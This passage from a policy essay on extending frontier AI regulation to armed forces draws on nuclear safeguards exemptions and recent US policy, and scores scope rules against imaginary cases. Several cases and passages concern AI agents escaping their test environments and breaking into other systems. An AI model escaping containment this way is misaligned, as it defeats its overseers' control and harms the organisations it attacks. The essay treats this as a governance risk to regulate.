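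Secrecy makes this option hard to judge from outside. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the administration kept its framework for evaluating frontier models private after reviewing it with the companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Unless the standard is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the army's assessors apply the same one as the civilian regulator. The government could publish the criteria and give the legislature a yearly count of the models assessed, refused and approved by waiver.

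Cleared national assessors won't reassure a rival state, which has no reason to trust them. A treaty would need to give foreign inspectors some access, and the nuclear inspection system has two useful precedents. A state can ask IAEA inspectors to read sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves. It can also reject an inspector it doesn't trust, but if repeated refusals hinder inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board.

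### Declared exemptions and the AUKUS submarines

The nuclear system also has a clause for military exemptions. Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Some military uses are still legal for these countries, and the main one is fuel for submarines. Paragraph 14 of IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), often called INFCIRC/153, sets out how such a country can take material out of safeguards:

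- It tells the agency about the activity and confirms that the activity doesn't break any promise to use that material only peacefully.
- It confirms that the material won't go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
- It agrees with the agency, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances of the exemption, and keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
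- Safeguards return as soon as the material goes back to a peaceful activity.

The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

An AI version could work similarly. A defence ministry would identify the exempt model to the regulator by a hash of its weights, without disclosing what the model was for. It would also report the model's training compute, promise not to use it for a short list of banned purposes, and give an end date for the exemption. Civilian duties would apply again if the model, or anything trained from it, went to a civilian customer.

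AUKUS is the first serious test of paragraph 14 in decades. Under this 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping Australia replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry only conventional weapons. In June 2026 the three partners told the IAEA's board that talks on Australia's exemption were continuing. *Any other business (AUKUS partners' update)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) adds that the agency had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. Brazil is also negotiating, and South Korea held its first technical meeting with the agency in October. *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* (Korea JoongAng Daily) reports that no country has concluded an arrangement, 54 years after the IAEA published the clause. That is weaker evidence against the clause than it sounds, because very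 few countries without nuclear weapons have tried to build nuclear submarines.

Governments also disagree about who can approve an exemption. At the board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador said the board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. The AUKUS partners had made the same argument about Australia in *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). They defended the right to negotiate "directly and in confidence" and promised to send the result to the board for "appropriate action".

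It isn't clear whether "appropriate action" includes the power to refuse. Mayhew, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, notes that opponents of AUKUS have mainly asked for a special committee of the board to negotiate a model arrangement. An AI treaty should settle this before anyone asks for an exemption. If every member has to agree, any member can veto a rival's military software, but if a few officials negotiate in private, the other members will suspect favouritism.

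Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, objects to the clause, calling it a loophole that creates a "safeguards gap" because the agency loses track of material that may be uranium enriched enough for a bomb. He also points out that each exemption sets a precedent. The AUKUS partners reply that other checks will let the agency confirm that nobody has diverted declared material at any stage of a submarine's life. Nobody can say who is right until an arrangement exists and its terms are known.

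So far the clause has worked best as a condition of supply. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, says the AUKUS partners' agreement allows nuclear material to go to Australia only once the exemption is in place. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States wouldn't trust South Korea with fuel if the talks with the agency went badly. AI companies and chipmakers could likewise refuse to supply a foreign defence ministry until it had declared an exemption. But this would put pressure only on countries that depend on imports, so it would have little effect on the United States and a shrinking effect on China.

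Models are also harder to track than uranium. An inspector who knows how much fuel a navy has received can tell from the accounts if a kilogram is missing, but nothing goes missing when a ministry secretly copies a declared exempt model to another site. The declared compute is easier to check, although this requires monitoring that armies dislike.

### The military rules that already exist

Before relying on a separate military agreement, a drafter should check what existing ones require. American policy was more detailed under President Biden. The framework issued with his National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024 banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess risks and run tests before high-impact uses. NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum and its "associated guidance" in June 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) calls the old policy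 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers.

NSPM-11 still requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the term again and so creates no duty to report accidents. Such a duty may exist in the classified annex or in the policies that agencies had to write by early September.

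Critics disagree about whether the change makes policy more cautious. EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 together with the June order on testing frontier models as a sign of more caution. Both could be right, since the administration wants earlier warning about dangerous models and also wants to get them to soldiers faster. The memorandum is an instruction from the president to his own officials. Nobody can enforce it in court, and the next president can withdraw it; Biden's version lasted about 19 months.

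International arrangements are weaker still. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to test military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These practices are sensible, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not.

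The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also produced only voluntary texts. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, both backed the text from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States backed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China didn't. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

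In 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In 2025, it passed a follow-up resolution arranging informal discussions in Geneva. Both resolutions are recommendations. The talks on autonomous weapons might produce a binding agreement, but on a narrower subject.

Leaving military AI to "a separate process" therefore means leaving it, for now, to voluntary promises and each army's own policy. That choice would be easier to defend if the civilian rule set a deadline for a military agreement, and either expired or automatically extended to armed forces if the deadline was missed.

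### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor.

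The accord covers military systems only indirectly, since none of its four commitments mentions armed forces as customers or developers. If the Pentagon buys a model from one of the six companies, that company should have monitored and audited it during training, which is a benefit. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also promise controls during "deployment". It isn't clear how a company could keep that promise on a classified network that it can't see into and may not change without permission.

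The accord would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained for itself or the work of defence contractors that didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, among the companies that attended the meeting without signing.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. A dialogue doesn't oblige either army to do anything, and it's unclear whether either side intends to discuss its military models. The incident channel could matter more, because an early call might stop a rival from mistaking an army's stray AI agents for a deliberate attack. But that army would first have to notice the breach and admit it.

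### Whether great powers would accept any limit

The usual objection to covering armed forces is that the strongest states will never allow it. Frontier AI might decide a war, a rival could cheat, and a government that had restricted its own military would be blamed for losing. If this is right, pursuing any option except exclusion would waste time, and insisting on military coverage could even prevent a civilian agreement that states would otherwise have signed.

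The best reply is that great powers have accepted serious limits on their forces before. The United States and Russia both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required them to open their stockpiles to inspectors and destroy the weapons. The United States missed the original ten-year deadline by about 16 years, but finished in 2023.

Many frontier AI duties are also less demanding than disarmament. An army that failed to secure, isolate and monitor its models would mainly endanger itself, and NSPM-11 already calls for controllable systems. A country can impose these duties on its own forces through national law without waiting for a rival to agree, as it does with rules on military explosives or aircraft maintenance.

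An important weakness in the comparison with chemical weapons is that few generals now think they can manage without AI. By the 1990s the superpowers' generals could manage without nerve gas because it was awkward to use and they had other weapons. NSPM-11 promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, and a government that expects such an advantage has little reason to give it up in negotiations. Bans also do not guarantee compliance, as Syria showed by using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

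The argument from self-interest is also incomplete, because an army may want its agents under control and still refuse to let anyone check that they are. Internal rules depend on people who are in a hurry, and Sullivan's account of the Pentagon suggests that it now treats delay as the greater danger. Self-interest gives a ministry good reasons to stop its model from attacking its own side, but weaker ones to protect civilians in another country or to tell its supplier's competitor about a flaw that both companies' models share.

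Trager and colleagues suggest starting a civilian regime with a small group of states and adding others over time. Allies could do the same for military models, perhaps beginning with declared exemptions and a shared rule for reporting escaped agents. This would give them practice in checking one another's claims without exposing secrets to an enemy. It wouldn't reduce the danger from a power that stayed out, and if the United States and China both stayed out, the group would exclude most frontier developers.

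The objection is therefore strongest against foreign inspection of great powers' military models, which looks out of reach for now. It is much weaker against duties on the companies that supply those armies, or against a national law with security-cleared assessors. A drafter can propose both today without a rival's consent, but the government would still have to agree to give someone outside its defence ministry the power to refuse approval.

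## Testing a scope rule on hard cases

A drafter can find many of a rule's mistakes before anyone adopts it by inventing awkward cases and checking which ones the wording covers. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He grades existing definitions of AI on these and other criteria as yes, no or debatable. He admits his grades are subjective, but points out that courts also have to give yes-or-no answers eventually.

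Whether a case needs regulating depends on the purpose of the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends thresholds that match a law's purpose. For example, a headcount exemption suits a law meant to spare start-ups, but a small firm can still build a dangerous model. The purpose here is to prevent catastrophes as SB 53 defines them.

### Eight cases and four simple rules

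All eight cases are imaginary. Each general-purpose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train unless the case gives another figure.

- A company's model plans an army's supplies. Tests have found nothing dangerous in it, and an officer approves every order.
- A company's chatbot gives people substantial help with making a pathogen. It only answers questions.
- A university's small biology model, which took 10^23 FLOP to train, can help design more dangerous viruses.
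- A laboratory run by an intelligence service is secretly training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has tested it yet.
- An army downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) until it can write attacks on well-defended networks. Staff launch the attacks themselves.
- A small vision model steers a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Nobody approves the strike.
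- A company's agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into another organisation's systems.
- A hospital trains a large model to summarise patients' records. Tests have found nothing dangerous in it.

This section tests the four rules in their simplest form. The civilian-only rule covers all AI except AI in military or intelligence use. The capability rule covers a model once a test has found that it has a listed dangerous capability. The scale rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and any copies of them. The autonomy rule covers systems that take consequential actions without a person's approval.

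The marks below are judgements made for the exercise, not data. A question mark means that someone could reasonably give the other answer.

| Case | Should a rule cover it? | Civilian-only | Capability | Scale | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army supply planner | No? | No? | No | Yes (false alarm) | No |
| Pathogen chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (miss) |
| Small biology model | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No (miss) | No (miss) |
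| Secret state laboratory | Yes? | No? (miss) | No? (miss) | Yes? | No (miss) |
| Army's fine-tuned model | Yes? | No (miss) | Yes? | Yes? | No? (miss) |
| Loitering munition | No? | No | No | No | Yes (false alarm) |
| Escaped agent | Yes? | Yes | No? (miss) | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital model | No? | Yes (false alarm) | No | Yes (false alarm) | No |

### The disputed marks

Fifteen of the 40 marks are open to dispute, six of them about whether a rule should cover the case at all.

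The "no" answers for the supply planner and the hospital assume that the tests were good. The supply planner's "no" is less certain, because by late 2026 even a cheap commercial model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. The state laboratory gets a "yes" because nobody knows what a model of that size can do until somebody tests it. The army's fine-tuned model also gets a "yes", because thieves could copy even a lawful cyberweapon, or an attack could spread beyond its target. A drafter who trusted the army to prevent both the theft and the spread would answer "no".

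The "no" for the munition assumes a single weapon with a small warhead, which would rarely hurt more than 50 people, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. But a swarm of thousands could easily exceed the threshold, and even a single munition needs some kind of weapons law. The "yes" for the escaped agent assumes that the rule should cover incidents well short of a catastrophe, as all the 2026 escapes were. SB 53 supports that reading because it covers foreseeable risks from a company's development, storage and use of a model, as well as from its deployment, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

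The civilian-only rule leaves out the supply planner because the rule classifies systems by their use. If it classified them by who built the model, it would cover the planner, which would be a false alarm. The rule would also cover the secret laboratory if a science ministry ran the laboratory for civilian research.

The capability rule misses the laboratory and the escaped agent because nobody has made a finding yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this the problem of determination time. A duty is hard to impose if it must begin before anyone can know whether the developer has crossed the threshold. If an earlier version of the agent had failed a test, the rule would probably cover the escape. The "yes" for the biology model assumes a definition that, unlike California's, isn't limited to general-purpose models. The "yes" for the fine-tuned model assumes that somebody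 tests it again after the army changes it.

The scale rule covers the secret laboratory in principle but not in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all the jurisdictions it examined rely on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check that they have disclosed every relevant run. The rule covers the army's fine-tuned model because it counts the original training, whereas the EU's one-third test wouldn't make the army a provider. But counting the original training would also bring in every hobbyist who adapts a large open-weight model, a drawback that the eight cases don't show.

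The autonomy rule excludes the army's fine-tuned model only because staff launch each attack. If they left it running unattended overnight, the rule would cover it.

### Counting misses and false alarms

If a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, a rule's score is *w* × misses + false alarms, and a lower score is better.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Score if both count equally | Score if a miss counts ten times |
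|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Civilian-only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 | 5 | 41 |

The capability rule scores best when a miss and a false alarm count equally, but the scale rule scores best when a miss counts ten times as much. If a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, the two rules tie when 2*w* = *w* + 2, which gives *w* = 2. On this scoring, anyone who thinks a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer the scale rule. A missed pandemic is surely worse than two unnecessary audits, but false alarms also do harm. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and adds that it makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted.

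Small changes to the cases or thresholds would alter the ranking. If an earlier version of the escaped agent had failed a test, the capability rule would have only one miss and a score of 10, beating the scale rule's 12. If the drafter raised the compute threshold to California's 10^26, the scale rule would cover only the state laboratory, leaving it with four misses and a score of 40, almost as bad as the autonomy rule.

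The choice of cases also makes the civilian-only rule look better than it should, because only one of them is a harmless civilian system. Adding ten harmless shop chatbots would worsen its score from 21 to 31 and leave the capability rule's at 20. Real laws reduce the burden on harmless systems by combining the military exclusion with another trigger, such as the EU's compute threshold.

### A combined rule

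The reach of a scope rule depends on whether its triggers are joined by "or" or "and", as well as on the triggers themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May version covered a model that used more than 10^26 FLOP *or* was likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so it could include dangerous models that were trained more efficiently. The final version covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost over $100 million. This reduced the risk of covering models that weren't dangerous, because cheap models would fall out of scope as computing prices fell.

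A drafter can join criteria with "or" to decide which models need testing, and with "and" to decide which need lasting duties. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend something similar in *Training Compute Thresholds*, with compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Developers could drop a precaution if tests later showed it was unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute and capability thresholds as tools for different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after deployment, which is a reason to add autonomy to the scope rule.

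In plain words, the rule could be:

1. Anyone who plans to train a model with more than 10^25 operations must tell the regulator before starting and have the model tested for dangerous capabilities. So must anyone who trains an existing model further to strengthen such a capability, however little compute it takes. The regulator can order tests of any other model that it has good reason to suspect.
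2. If the tests find a dangerous capability or can't rule one out, whoever holds the model must protect it from theft, add safeguards and report serious incidents. If the tests find nothing, these duties don't apply.
3. Nobody may let a model that needs testing under clause 1 act without a person's approval, even during a test, unless they limit what it can reach, record what it does and can stop it.
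4. Clauses 1 to 3 bind the state, including its armed forces. Assessors with security clearance, who don't report to the programme, test military models. An army can declare an exemption for how it uses a model, but not from testing, protection against theft or reporting an escape. Weapons that use small, specialised models come under weapons law.

The regulator has the power to order tests partly because of New York's experience with an earlier AI rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't.

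The law should also say who can change the 10^25 figure, and allow them to replace compute with another measure. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the government had to keep revising the number until the measure itself was useless. The Institute for Law & AI adds that American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would need to give the agency this power explicitly.

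### Where the combined rule still fails

The combined rule covers the pathogen chatbot, the army's fine-tuned model and the escaped agent, and leaves the munition to weapons law. It requires a test for the supply planner and the hospital model, but imposes no lasting obligations after that.

The rule still gets the small biology model wrong unless somebody alerts the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a scheme could have several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks. Heim and Koessler aren't sure that the obvious candidate, a lower compute threshold for biology, would work. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so the threshold would cover a great many laboratories, and data quality matters more to what these tools can do. A trigger based on the data, such as genomes of viruses that infect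 people, might be better.

The rule formally covers the secret laboratory but would probably miss it in practice. An intelligence service that hides a training run from its own parliament won't report it to the regulator. A foreign intelligence service has no duty to report, and neither does a foreign army that downloads an open-weight model.

On paper, the combined rule has one miss and requires testing two harmless models. If each unnecessary test counts as a full false alarm, its score is 12, the same as the scale rule's. If a test is a tenth as burdensome as lasting duties, the score is 10.2. The combined rule catches no more of these cases than scale alone, but its mistakes about harmless models are less burdensome, which lets a drafter keep the compute threshold low.

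Even that result overstates how well the rule works, because the rule was written to fit these cases. A drafter should ask somebody else for a second set of cases. It would likely include a small model that learned a dangerous skill from a larger one's answers, and a chatbot that advises a president in a nuclear crisis. The regulator would again have to hear about the small model. The combined rule could miss the chatbot, since bad advice isn't on the usual lists of dangerous capabilities and the president makes the decision.

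### Published proposals that combine triggers

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law, because the Commission can designate models below the Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can rebut the presumption that it poses such risk. The hospital could therefore ask for an exemption, but it would have to show that its model was less capable than the most advanced ones, which isn't quite the same as showing that it was harmless.

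The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, resembles the first clause. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that used more than 10^26 operations would have to submit its model to the Department of Energy before deploying it, and the tests would cover risks including loss of control and use as a weapon. That threshold would exempt the pathogen chatbot from testing. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

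Anthropic would also use one test for which developers are covered and another for when the government can block a model. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under a draft bill the company has since sent to members of Congress, the government could block a model only over a near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

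Under the money test, the hospital wouldn't even have to pay for testing, but the test would also exclude the university's biology model and probably the army's fine-tuned one. Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge, having lost two models in June because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary. That doesn't make the requirement a bad idea, though a court may be slow to act when an agent has already escaped control.

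The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would base duties on what a system can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It grew out of a June draft that combined compute, revenue of more than $500 million and a definition of catastrophic risk that included harmful autonomous action (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). A separate AI Kill Switch Act would make certain developers keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*), which is part of what the third clause requires. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain.

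*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes replacing model triggers with regulation of the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so a definition based on the model soon goes out of date. Their approach handles the escaped agent well, because the company would have duties before anyone had tested the agent. But it would miss the university, the army and the state laboratory, because it is designed for large businesses. They don't claim that it should be the only kind of AI regulation.

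Military developers are the main gap in these proposals. The EU excludes military systems outright. A revenue test doesn't fit a defence ministry, and Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would fit one only if the law's definition of "developer" also included the state.
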